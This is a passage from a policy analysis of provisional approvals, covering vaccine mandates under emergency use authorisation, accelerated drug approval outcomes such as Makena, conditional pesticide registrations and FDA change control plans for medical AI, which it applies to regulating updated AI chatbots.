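Eight service members then challenged the new order. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in their case, *Rempfer v. Sharfstein* (2009), is the closest to the problem of updated AI systems, because the 1950s trial in textile workers had tested an earlier version of the vaccine. The Pentagon later contracted with Merck to develop a version for large-scale production, and then with Michigan's health department, whose operation a private company took over. The plaintiffs argued that a trial of the old version could not show that the current one worked.

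The court agreed that the versions of the anthrax vaccine differed but upheld the FDA's approval. Under an established FDA protocol, a manufacturer can change how it makes a product without new clinical studies if data show that the versions are comparable. The FDA had traced the vaccine's development from one version to the next. It had also found that each version protected animals against anthrax spores, and that people produced similar antibodies in response to the military's version and the current one. The judges deferred to the FDA's scientific judgement, and the plaintiffs had offered no scientific evidence against it.

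The plaintiffs also argued that the trial included too few inhalation cases. The court answered that whether to count those cases separately was a scientific question, since nobody would insist on separate statistics for "morning anthrax" and "afternoon anthrax". The FDA pooled the cases because anthrax bacteria produce the same toxins however they enter the body, and the vaccine works by raising antibodies against those toxins.

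The court ruled on whether the FDA had acted reasonably and did not compare the versions itself. Plaintiffs with contrary data might have had a better chance.

### Employers and the "option to accept or refuse"

COVID-19 vaccines raised the question for civilians, because an EUA comes with a duty to tell recipients that they can refuse. Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital system, nonetheless made vaccination a condition of employment in spring 2021, when every available vaccine had only an EUA. In *Bridges v. Houston Methodist Hospital*, 117 employees sued, arguing in part that federal law barred the hospital from requiring an unapproved product.

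A federal judge dismissed the case on 12 June 2021. He held that the EUA statute gives powers and duties to the health secretary and "neither expands nor restricts the responsibilities of private employers". He also rejected the claim of coercion, writing that an employee who refused the vaccine would "simply need to work somewhere else". Texas law protected workers from being fired only if they had refused to commit a crime, and taking a vaccine is not a crime. The federal appeals court for Texas upheld the ruling in 2022.

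The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, reached the same result in July 2021. Its opinion, *Whether Section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act Prohibits Entities* (2021), relies mainly on the word "informed". The Office read the clause as a duty to give information, not a limit on mandates. Another provision limits the statute's legal effect to people who carry out an authorised activity, such as giving the vaccine, which most employers do not do. If the clause restricted mandates, a university that ran its own vaccination clinic could not require students to be vaccinated, while one that sent them to a pharmacy could. The Office also thought that Congress would have stated a ban on mandates explicitly.

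The Office admitted that this reading did not fully explain why Congress wanted people to be told they could refuse, if an employer could penalize them heavily for refusing. It answered that the information was still true, because almost no civilian was under a direct legal order to be vaccinated. The 2005 anthrax EUA was another difficulty, because the FDA had forbidden any penalty for refusing that vaccine. The Office attributed that condition to the court order then in force, which rested on section 1107 rather than on the EUA statute.

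The military was different, because a soldier who refuses an order can face prosecution. When Congress created EUAs in 2003, it added section 1107a (*Emergency use products* in the U.S. Code), which lets only the president waive the "option" condition for troops. The committee report on the law and the Pentagon both understood this as a power to waive service members' "right" to refuse. The Office of Legal Counsel thought the president would be waiving only a duty to inform. It still advised the Pentagon to get a waiver before ordering vaccination, since officers would otherwise have to tell troops they had a choice and then order them to take the vaccine. On either reading, the Pentagon was unlikely to order vaccination without a presidential waiver.

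### Licensed doses and EUA doses

The Pentagon waited for full approval before requiring COVID-19 vaccination, instead of using a waiver. The FDA licensed Pfizer's vaccine on 23 August 2021, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered vaccination the next day, according to the complaint in *Coker v. Austin*. His order applied only to fully licensed vaccines.

The FDA licensed Pfizer's vaccine under the brand name Comirnaty but kept the EUA in force for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which many clinics already had in stock. The agency described the two as "legally distinct with certain differences that do not impact safety or effectiveness". US Senator Ron Johnson quoted this wording when he asked the agency to explain it (Johnson (2021)). Troops who received a vial with an EUA label could reasonably ask whether the order covered it.

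Sixteen service members challenged the military's COVID-19 vaccine mandate in *Doe v. Austin* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida. The Pentagon argued that the doses were interchangeable because the contents of the vials were the same. Judge Allen Winsor disagreed because a vaccine licence covers the factory and the labelling as well as the formula. Doses that Pfizer had shipped before 23 August, or made at a plant outside the licence, were therefore still under emergency use authorisation (EUA). He pointed out that Pfizer was still producing vials labelled as unapproved (The Star News Network's *Uncertainty Surrounds Distribution Status of FDA Fully Approved Pfizer COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021)). Without a presidential waiver, the Pentagon could not order troops to take a vaccine that had only an EUA.

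The plaintiffs still lost their request for an immediate halt to the mandate, because they had not shown that the Pentagon would make them take such a dose. The judge left open the possibility that the Pentagon could require doses from vials that carried an EUA label but met the terms of the licence. Another court followed his ruling in *Crosby v. Austin* (2022), where the plaintiff had not claimed that anyone refused him a licensed dose or offered him only one that fell outside the licence. In December 2022, Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to drop the mandate, which ended much of the remaining litigation.

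### Cases that turned on other questions

Most later rulings on COVID-19 mandates did not depend on approval status. Employees of the Los Angeles school district first sued in March 2021 over the vaccines' emergency use authorization (EUA), but the challenge that went furthest rested on the Constitution. In *Health Freedom Def. Fund, Inc. v. Carvalho* (2025), an 11-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on that challenge even though the district had withdrawn its policy, because the complaint asked for dismissed workers to get their jobs back.

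The court applied rational-basis review, the most lenient constitutional test, which a policy passes if officials could reasonably have believed it served a legitimate purpose. It relied on *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, the 1905 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a fine for refusing smallpox vaccination. Judge Mark Bennett wrote for the majority that policymakers could reasonably conclude the vaccines would protect public health and safety (Bloomberg Law's *Los Angeles Schools' Covid-19 Vaccine Mandate Backed by Court* (2025)).

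Judge Kenneth Lee, joined by Judge Daniel Collins, dissented in part. He argued that *Jacobson* should apply only to a vaccine that prevents transmission, and that the employees should have had a chance to present evidence on whether this one did (LCW's *Ninth Circuit Upholds School District's Vaccine Mandate*). The dispute was therefore about the vaccine's effects, and a licence would not have settled it. The employees took their argument about *Jacobson* to the Supreme Court in December 2025 (Health Freedom Defense Fund's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2025).

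The EUA argument has also failed on enforceability, a separate issue from the meaning of "option". An appeals ruling in the *Brock Appendix* (2026), a Supreme Court filing, rejected a claim that the plaintiffs had lost their option to refuse emergency-use drugs "without consequence". They had sued under section 1983, the main law for suing state and local officials over federal rights, and the court held that none of the sources they cited created a right enforceable under it. A plaintiff who reads the option clause correctly may therefore still have no way to enforce it.

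On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court decided two cases about federal mandates that accepted vaccines under emergency use authorization as well as licensed ones. In *NFIB v. OSHA* it blocked a rule that would have made employers with 100 or more workers require either vaccination or masks and weekly tests. The majority held that Congress had given the workplace safety agency power over workplace hazards, not public health in general. In *Biden v. Missouri* it let the health department require vaccination of staff at hospitals and other facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money, because Congress had authorized the department to set health and safety conditions for that funding. The vaccines were the same in both cases, and the justices based their decisions on what each agency's statute allowed.

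### Requiring people to use an AI system

Most AI proposals impose duties on developers, so cases about compelling recipients offer little guidance on them. A developer that objected to a testing requirement could not rely on bodily integrity, which Judge Sullivan ranked among the highest public concerns. It could argue that the agency lacked the power, as the employers did in *NFIB*, and that argument would be serious if an agency tried to license frontier models under an old consumer or workplace law. It could also argue that the regulator broke its own procedures. An AI regulator that invited comments on a narrow clearance and then widened it without inviting more would repeat the FDA's mistake over anthrax.

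The comparison is closer when people are required to use a system that has only provisional clearance. *Bridges* suggests that if a hospital required nurses to follow an AI system's advice on which patients to see first, it would usually win a lawsuit unless a statute or contract protected the nurses. Their case would be weaker than the vaccine plaintiffs' in one respect, because the requirement would not involve an injection. But the system's mistakes would affect patients, who may not know that the hospital uses it, and ordinary rules on consent to treatment would not necessarily require a doctor to tell them.

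A benefits office that accepts claims only through a chatbot raises a harder problem. The judge in *Bridges* relied on the employee's freedom to work elsewhere, but a claimant has no second benefits office to go to. The Constitution would give some protection whatever the chatbot's approval status. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments. That ruling protects current recipients from losing benefits unfairly, but it does not guarantee applicants a human to deal with.

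Legislators who want people to be able to refuse a provisionally cleared AI system could learn from the difference between the two vaccine laws. The anthrax plaintiffs succeeded under Section 1107 because it restricted the Pentagon directly, required consent and gave one named official the power to waive that requirement. The EUA clause directs a regulator to ensure that people are informed, and it has not stopped employers from dismissing those who refuse. An AI law that copied the EUA clause would probably give a claimant little more than an on-screen notice.

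A strong right to refuse also has drawbacks. The benefits office would have to keep staff for people who opted out, and a hospital might be unable to safely run two ways of ranking patients. In the anthrax case, a procedural error by the FDA ended compulsory vaccination for the whole force, including troops who faced a real risk of attack. A waiver like the president's would help in such cases, but officials might use it routinely if signing it carried no political risk.

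### When an update makes a different legal product

*Rempfer* and *Doe v. Austin* reached seemingly conflicting results because they answered separate questions. The court in *Rempfer* decided whether the FDA could use old evidence to approve a changed version of a vaccine, and it let the evidence carry over. In *Doe v. Austin*, Judge Winsor decided whether an existing approval covered a particular vial, which depended on the terms of the licence, and he treated apparently identical doses as different products.

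Both questions would arise for Wren, the invented chatbot whose maker compressed its weights on 23 September. Under *Rempfer*, the regulator could rely on its tests of the original version if someone collected data showing that the compressed one behaved comparably and the regulator accepted them. Until then, on Judge Winsor's reasoning, the compressed version would not be the approved product if the approval specified the weights, even if it gave the same answers. An approval that also specified the servers and software would exclude the original weights running on a different system, as the vaccine licence excluded doses from other factories.

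The regulator could avoid much of this by stating in the approval which changes it covers. It would be risky for a company to rely on an informal assurance, such as an official's email saying that an update was within its clearance. In 2003, the judge gave no weight to the 1997 letter that the Pentagon relied on.

Courts may also defer less on some of these questions than the *Rempfer* court did. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. A court would probably still respect a regulator's expertise on whether two versions of a model behave alike, because that is mostly a factual question. But whether a new system prompt counts as a "modification" under an AI law is at least partly a question of what the law means, so a regulator that treated every prompt change as a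 modification could lose in court even if its tests were sound.

A person under the mandate would also have trouble proving which version they had used. The service members in *Doe v. Austin* and *Crosby* failed because they could not show that they would receive a dose outside the licence, even though vaccine vials carry labels and batch numbers. A claimant who used Wren on 24 September would have no label identifying the version, and the version that refused the claim might be gone by the time a lawyer asked. A right to refuse unapproved versions would be of little use unless the law also required the operator to record which version handled each claim and disclose it on request.

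## How provisional approvals have turned out

Under provisional approval, a regulator accepts a company's promise to provide better evidence later. The fullest record of whether companies keep that promise comes from US accelerated approval, in which a drug is approved based on a surrogate endpoint and a confirmatory trial is supposed to follow. Cancer drugs accounted for more than 80% of these approvals between 2010 and 2020, so most of the research is about them.

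### Cancer drugs after accelerated approval

Researchers count indications, meaning one drug for one use, because the FDA may approve a drug for several cancers and later withdraw approval for only one. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff, in the medical journal JAMA in 2024, studied 129 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023, of which 46 had more than five years of follow-up. After a median of 6.3 years, 63% of the 46 had full approval, 22% had lost their approval and 15% were still waiting for a decision, according to HealthDay's *AACR*. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024) reported that 43% of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial. The FDA had therefore given full approval to at least about a fifth of the 46 without a trial showing that patients lived longer or better.

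That 43% may rise. Seven confirmatory trials had no results yet, and the researchers did not count benefits that other large studies may have found, according to Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024).

Two larger studies found similar proportions. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, looked only at whether trials had shown that patients lived longer. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, covered the programme from its start in 1992.

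| Study | Indications | Approved | Converted | Withdrawn | Still provisional | Shown to help patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff | 46 | 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% | 43% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 | 2012–2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% | 30% (longer life only) |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 | 1992–2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% | 33% of those converted (longer life only) |

The FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation of the first, so more drugs win full approval than are shown to extend life. Of the 51 indications that Naci and colleagues found had converted to full approval, 26 did so on a surrogate. Fifteen of those showed no survival benefit, and the effect on survival was unknown for the other 11. Cancer specialists have some reasons to accept this. Patients in a trial's comparison group often switch to the new drug when their disease worsens, which blurs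 any difference in survival, and a survival trial in a slow cancer can take a decade. Still, a conversion rate mostly reflects how demanding the second test was. If an AI regulator let a company confirm one benchmark score with another, it could expect a high conversion rate and learn little about harm.

Companies also often finish confirmatory trials late. Between 1992 and 2020, nearly half of the indications with accelerated approval had no completed confirmatory trial. Some companies never finished theirs, and the FDA withdrew the fertility drug Luveris in 2016 for that reason (Brennan, 2019, *Makena Withdrawal*). Tibau and colleagues put the median wait at 3.1 years for conversion to full approval and 3.8 years for withdrawal. These medians exclude the 34 indications still pending, so the typical wait is longer.

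### What patients gained from early access

Tibau and colleagues cite an estimate that the programme has brought important drugs to market about three years earlier than the ordinary route would have. Patients with only a year to live could not have waited that long. One of these drugs was imatinib, which greatly lengthened the lives of people with chronic myeloid leukaemia.

Naci and colleagues estimated the years of life gained from early access to provisionally approved drugs. They used insurance claims to estimate how many people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for those aged 65 and over, received each drug before the FDA converted its approval to full approval or withdrew it. They then fitted survival curves to the trial results and compared patients' expected survival on the new drug with survival on the trial's comparison treatment. By their estimate, about 179,000 people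 got early access between 2012 and 2020 and gained about 76,000 years of life in total, or about five months each.

Three of the 90 indications, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gains. Forty-one produced none, and four shortened lives in the model. About 30,000 people took a drug for an indication that later lost its approval. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, which is above the $100,000 to $150,000 that US analysts usually treat as the limit of good value.

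Defenders can fairly reply that nobody knew in 2014 which three indications would make up for the rest, and that insisting on proof would have delayed those three along with the failures. But the failures were partly predictable. Indications whose first trial rated poorly on a European scale of clinical benefit took a median of 3.8 years to convert to full approval, against 2.4 for the others. Drugs that carried the FDA's most serious safety warning from the start also took longer, 4.6 years against 2.9. A stricter entry test might have kept out some weak drugs with little loss to patients.

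These results depend on what would have happened without accelerated approval, which nobody could observe. The model assumes that patients would have had the older treatment until the date of conversion. Companies might instead have finished their trials sooner, because they could not have sold the drug until then, or they might have dropped some drugs altogether. Capping early access in the model at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, lowered the cost per year of life to about $179,000. Records of past approvals can show how often companies delivered the evidence they owed, but any estimate of lives saved requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

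### Europe's yearly renewals

The EMA's review of its first ten years of conditional authorisation, to mid-2016, covered 30 medicines. Eleven had moved to standard authorisation, after four years on average. Companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, the EU had revoked none, and 17 still had conditional authorisation.

The EMA can renew a conditional authorisation year after year. In 2014 the EU conditionally authorised Translarna for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The trial the company was required to run missed its main goal in 2015, and a second trial that the EMA requested did not confirm a benefit either. The EMA advised against renewal in 2023, and after further reviews the European Commission ended the authorisation in March 2025. Families with no other treatment preferred an unproven drug to none, and regulators found it hard to withdraw.

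### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because women who took it in an earlier trial were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed to test whether their babies were healthier, and it had not shown that they were. The FDA judged that later births would probably mean healthier babies, and required a second trial to check.

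The company had started that trial in November 2009, more than a year before the approval, but the last participant's final visit was in October 2018. The FDA had extended the deadline by two years. Most of the 1,708 women were in Russia and Ukraine. Americans had little reason to risk a placebo when a doctor could prescribe the drug. The patient representative on the FDA's advisory committee later said that, if offered a place in such a trial while Makena was on sale, "I would find a way to get it."

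In March 2019 Amag, the fourth of Makena's five owners, announced that the trial had failed. The drug had not improved the babies' health, and it had not delayed births, the effect that had justified its approval. Amag had by then earned more than $1 billion from it.

Removing the drug took another four years. In October 2019 the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal, but five of the six practising obstetricians among them wanted to keep the drug while the company gathered more data. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company asked for a hearing, which was held in October 2022. According to Witten (2023), *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, the advisers there voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit, a point the company accepted. They also voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show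 the drug worked for its approved use, and 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market during another trial.

Covis, the last owner, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk than the first, and identified 87 higher-risk participants who seemed to have benefited. It offered to narrow the label to women like them. The FDA's drug centre answered in *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) that no properly defined group had responded better in either trial, and that the company had chosen its group partly from the results at each trial site. Covis also warned that women would turn to pharmacies that mix their own versions, and that Black women, who have higher rates of premature birth, would lose the only approved treatment. The centre thought that leaving an unproven drug on the market would not help those women.

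The FDA withdrew Makena and its eight generic copies with immediate effect on 6 April 2023, although the company had asked for a delay (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). Nobody had proved by then that the drug was ineffective. One adviser, a statistician, said they were "basically back to square zero". FDA staff estimated in their slides for the hearing that another trial would probably take ten years or more.

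### The reforms of 2022

The December 2022 amendment lets the FDA require confirmatory trials to start early, and it removes the need for a public hearing like the one that took two years to arrange for Makena. It did not apply to Makena because it exempted withdrawals already under way. HealthDay (2024) quoted an FDA spokesperson as saying that the agency could now act "more quickly".

The first withdrawal under the new procedure suggests that the process can be faster. The FDA notified the maker of Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, in July 2023 and made its final decision in February 2024. That took seven months, compared with 30 for Makena. But the company had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the US, so it had less to gain from delay, and one case cannot show how long it would take to withdraw a profitable drug.

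The FDA has also used its power over confirmatory trials. In March 2024 Regeneron said that the agency had refused accelerated approval for its lymphoma drug odronextamab solely because the confirmatory trials had not enrolled enough patients.

Starting confirmatory trials early probably helps. Among converted indications, Tibau and colleagues found a median wait for full approval of 2.8 years where the confirmatory trial was already running at provisional approval and 5.6 years where it was not. Part of that gap may come from the companies, since a firm that is confident in its drug may start the trial earlier and work harder to finish it. The room for improvement is also limited, because 79% of the converted indications already had a trial running. Makena also had a trial running when it was approved. Requiring a trial to have started does little if patients then have no reason to join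 it.

Nobody can yet measure the reforms' overall effect. Half of all conversions to full approval take more than three years, so most drugs approved under the new rules have not had time to succeed or fail.

### Hydroxychloroquine

The shortest-lived case in this record is the EUA for hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two old malaria drugs, which lasted eleven weeks. The FDA issued it on 28 March 2020 to treat hospital patients with COVID-19, based on laboratory work and reports on small numbers of patients. It covered only doses from the national stockpile, for patients who could not join a trial.

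In late April the FDA warned doctors that hydroxychloroquine could cause dangerous heart rhythms. On 5 June the researchers running RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that 25.7% of 1,542 patients on the drug had died within 28 days, against 23.5% of 3,132 patients on usual care. Chance could explain the difference, but the result ruled out any large benefit. The US agency that had requested the emergency use authorization asked the FDA to revoke it, and the FDA did so on 15 June.

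Revoking this authorisation was easier than withdrawing Makena's approval. Deaths from COVID-19 come within weeks, so the trial could produce results quickly. The authorisation belonged to a government agency with no sales to protect, and the law does not require a hearing before the FDA revokes an EUA. But the decisive evidence came from British hospitals, which had been assigning patients to treatments at random since March for reasons unrelated to the EUA or American law. If every country had simply handed out the drug without randomised trials, the FDA would have had much less evidence.

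Revocation also did not remove the drugs from pharmacies. Both had full approval for malaria, and doctors could go on prescribing them for COVID-19.

### Pesticide registrations that nobody tracked

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can register a pesticide conditionally while the company completes missing studies, usually within one to four years. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to find out how often companies met those conditions, but concluded in *Pesticides* (2013) that this was unknown.

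The EPA's database gave an incorrect count of conditional registrations: 11,205 of 16,156 active registrations, or 69%. Staff could not change an entry to unconditional when a company had supplied everything it owed, and they had also used the label for unrelated matters, such as requests to change the wording on packaging. Finding the true figure would have required going through the paper files. Each of the 20 product managers looked after about 800 registrations, using spreadsheets, handwritten notes and memory.

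Some gaps in the evidence lasted for years, and the regulator can be at fault as well as the company. The EPA conditionally registered a product containing the weedkiller foramsulfuron in 2002, with two studies of its effects on plants due in 2004. In 2012, staff discovered that the agency had never received them. For the insecticide acetamiprid, the company submitted a honeybee study in 2001, before the registration, but the EPA still had not reviewed it a decade later.

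In partial defence of the EPA, most conditional registrations were for products much like ones already on sale, which the EPA believed met the same safety standard as any other. The EPA checked 544 newer registrations for new ingredients or uses and reported that companies had completed 96% of the required actions on time. The auditors could not confirm that figure because the EPA could not find some of the documents. Officials could not recall a case in which the late data had led them to cancel a registration.

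GAO reported the same lack of a tracking system in 1986, and the EPA said then that it was building one. GAO closed its recommendation in 2024, after concluding that an automated system was in place and that the EPA no longer granted conditional registrations for new active ingredients. But EPA's *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report* (2026) describes a spreadsheet of the data owed on new pesticides since 1999, which the agency was still moving to its new platform.

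### Why some cases ended and others lingered

Without an expiry date, regulators can leave a provisional approval unreviewed, as the pesticide files show. An expiry date forces them to review it, but not to make a final decision. The EPA's 2026 registration of dicamba, a weedkiller that farmers spray over growing crops, lasts two years, and every registration for that use so far has been conditional, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. Translarna also went through repeated provisional approvals for a decade.

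The approval holder's incentives probably matter more. Each extra year of Makena's trial was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to its owner, while the agency behind the hydroxychloroquine EUA gained nothing by waiting. A company has reason to finish a trial quickly if its drug works and to stall if the drug is weak. Among the breast cancer indications that Naci and colleagues examined, those with a survival benefit spent an average of 16 months in provisional status, compared with 36 months for those without one. As a result, more patients took the drugs that did not extend life. Tibau and colleagues suggest that doctors treat a late trial as a warning sign, and a regulator could likewise tighten the limits on a product the longer its evidence is overdue.

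The slow pace of evidence would be the hardest part of provisional approval to copy for AI. Makena was the same drug in 2023 as in 2011, so even a very late trial still tested the product on sale. The invented chatbot Wren had a new model within a month of its approval. A three-month study of the September version would finish in December, when users could no longer reach that version, and its maker could truthfully say that the results no longer applied. A provisional stage would need outcomes that show up within weeks, as deaths did in RECOVERY, or a rule for carrying evidence from one version to the next. It would also need a register of the studies the company must complete for each version. The EPA lost track of its pesticides when each had one set of studies to complete, and a chatbot that changed eight times in September could have eight sets.

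## Medical AI devices: approving future changes in advance

The FDA has faced a milder form of the chatbot's problem with software that reads scans or monitors patients, because companies wanted to keep retraining the software. The agency responded with the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets it review some future changes together with the device.

### When a changed device needs a new submission

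Most devices that the FDA reviews reach the US market through a premarket notification, called a 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification instead. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 807.81, a company must file a new 510(k) before it makes a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to the device's intended use. The company cannot amend its old 510(k) instead, according to the FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* For devices with premarket approval, a change generally needs a supplement if it affects safety or effectiveness at all. By the end of 2024, companies had filed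 53,315 supplements for 1,678 such devices, an average of about 32 each, based on figures in Carvalho (2025), *Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

The company first judges whether a change needs a new 510(k), using a series of questions in the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). A change usually needs no submission if it is made only to strengthen cybersecurity or only returns the device to its cleared specification. A submission is likely to be needed if the change creates a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, alters a safeguard needed to prevent serious harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance. The same questions apply if the company calls the change a "bug fix" or a "tweak".

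A change can require a filing whether it improves the device or makes it worse. If the company's risk assessment shows that a change could matter, the company must file even if every test goes well. It must also compare the changed device with the most recently cleared version and file if the changes since then together cross the threshold. This rule directly limits cumulative drift, whereas drug law has only the annual list of minor changes.

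Retraining an AI device tends to meet the test for a new review, because companies retrain models to make them more accurate, and a large gain in accuracy is a significant effect on effectiveness. In a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA expected many changes to AI devices to involve retraining on new data or altering the model's structure, and so to need review. Until then the agency had typically cleared "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input. Companies either left better data unused or went back to the FDA each time they wanted to use them.

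If Wren, the invented chatbot, were a device under this rule, its maker could probably have restored the original weights on 25 September without a submission, as long as nothing else had changed. Loosening the biology filter would probably have required a submission, because the filter protects against serious harm.

### From a discussion paper to a law

The 2019 paper proposed a two-part plan. One part would define a "region of potential changes" around the original device, and the other would set out the steps for making those changes safely. The FDA expected companies to report periodically on their updates. It was also open to some changes in what a device was for, such as from spotting early signs of a disease to helping doctors make a definitive diagnosis. It warned that it might need new legal powers to carry out this approach.

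In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA statutory power to approve future changes to medical devices in advance, in the same Act that tightened accelerated approval for drugs. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a change does not need a supplement or a new 510(k) if it is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. The device must stay within its intended use. The FDA can also require labelling, performance standards for the changes, and notification if the device stops working as intended. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials explained that the section covers every type of device and that plans are optional.

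The FDA published its detailed advice for AI devices as a draft in April 2023 and in final form in December 2024, then reissued it in August 2025 with the same three-part structure. The December 2024 version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, is more cautious than the 2019 paper. It excludes changes of intended use. It also relies less on regular reports. A company instead records each update in its own quality system, revises the label and summarises the changes when it next files a submission. For a 510(k) device, officials may therefore first see an update on the label or during an inspection. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes planned in advance, although it does not specify how detailed the plan must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

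### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists what the company intends to change. The FDA recommends that the company include only a limited number of specific changes that it can test. Typical changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from new makes of scanner, adding an input such as the patient's age, or improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The company also states how often it expects to update, whether a person or the software itself will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

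The modification protocol sets out how the company will make and check each change. It covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests and their pass marks, and the release of the update. The test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The company also has to check that a change meant to improve one measure does not worsen others (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary of the reissued guidance). The release plan covers what the company will tell users, how it will monitor the device in use, and when it would go back to the earlier version.

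In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. Before making any update, it must also consider how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all.

The FDA authorises the plan, which has its own title and version number, as part of the device. A company that wants to widen the plan usually has to file a new submission. A competitor that later seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to the device must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. That reference version stays fixed until the FDA clears a newer one.

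### A scan reader updated under its plan

Fibresolve, from the Californian company Imvaria, analyses chest CT scans and indicates whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring lung disease that doctors struggle to distinguish from more than 200 others. In 2024 the FDA authorised the program together with a plan for future changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra et al., 2026), co-written by Imvaria researchers, describes an update made under that plan.

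The first version used only the scan. The second adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out), and combines the two models' results. If any of these three facts is missing, the program uses the first version. The company made no other changes, and the FDA's guidance mentions adding inputs such as age as a change suitable for a plan.

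The test set was the same 300 patients the company had used to test the original device. They came from two US centres, and 83 had IPF. Specialists had made each diagnosis jointly, with surgical tissue from 95% of the patients. Neither version had been trained on any of these cases. The company measured sensitivity, the share of IPF patients the program flagged, and specificity, the share of other patients it did not flag.

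| Measure | Pass mark | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Change in sensitivity | Less than 10 points worse, allowing for chance | | 3.6 points better (range: 1.2 worse to 9.1 better) |
| Change in specificity | Less than 10 points worse, allowing for chance | | 1.4 points better (range: 0.5 worse to 3.7 better) |

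Version 2 passed on every measure, and the company needed no new submission. The new version found only three more of the 83 IPF patients and raised only three fewer false alarms among the other 217. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them, which could be due to chance. The plan required only that the update not make the device much worse.

The plan would not cover an update that predicted which patients will die soonest, because telling a doctor how long a patient is likely to live is a different use from helping with a diagnosis. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues mention earlier work in which a version of Fibresolve predicted deaths from lung disease, so the company may already be able to make such an update. The company would still have to file a new submission to market the updated program, even if it passed all the tests in the table.

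The choice of comparison also matters. Version 2 had to match the version that the FDA authorised. If each update only had to match the one before it, the program could lose three points of sensitivity each time and still pass. After five updates, it would miss 15 more of every 100 patients with IPF. If each update had to match the authorised version, the program would fail within a few updates. Wren's maker made the mistake of testing its warmer model against the previous day's version.

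Reusing the same 300 patients is the weakest part of the evidence. The company knew the first version's overall results on them when it built the second, and with each reuse it learns more about what passes the test. But a new test set would take years to build. The 300 cases date from 2005 to 2018, and the typical patient waited 213 days for a final diagnosis. Without reuse, the company would have needed something close to a new clinical study to support an update that gave six more correct answers.

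Pass marks also leave in place any weaknesses the regulator accepted at the start. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions caught only 11.8% of IPF cases. The pass marks did not require the company to do better for these patients, although an early diagnosis might help them most.

### What falls outside a plan

The FDA's guidance describes six hypothetical devices, each with an update that falls within its plan and at least one that does not. Four of them show how the agency distinguishes the two kinds of update.

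| Device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for intensive-care patients | Retraining to cut false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin of the original | Claiming to predict a crisis before it begins |
| Reader of skin photographs | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed standard | Accepting images from a heat camera; giving results directly to patients |
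| Adviser on ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients by the agreed method | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| X-ray reader that flags misplaced feeding tubes | Retraining to raise sensitivity; working with more X-ray machines | Also detecting collapsed lungs |

In the X-ray example, the new function for collapsed lungs is as accurate as the approved one for feeding tubes. The company must still file a submission because the FDA has not considered what happens when doctors rely on it for that purpose. In the ventilator example, the change was on the list, but the update still falls outside the plan because the company did not check it in the agreed way.

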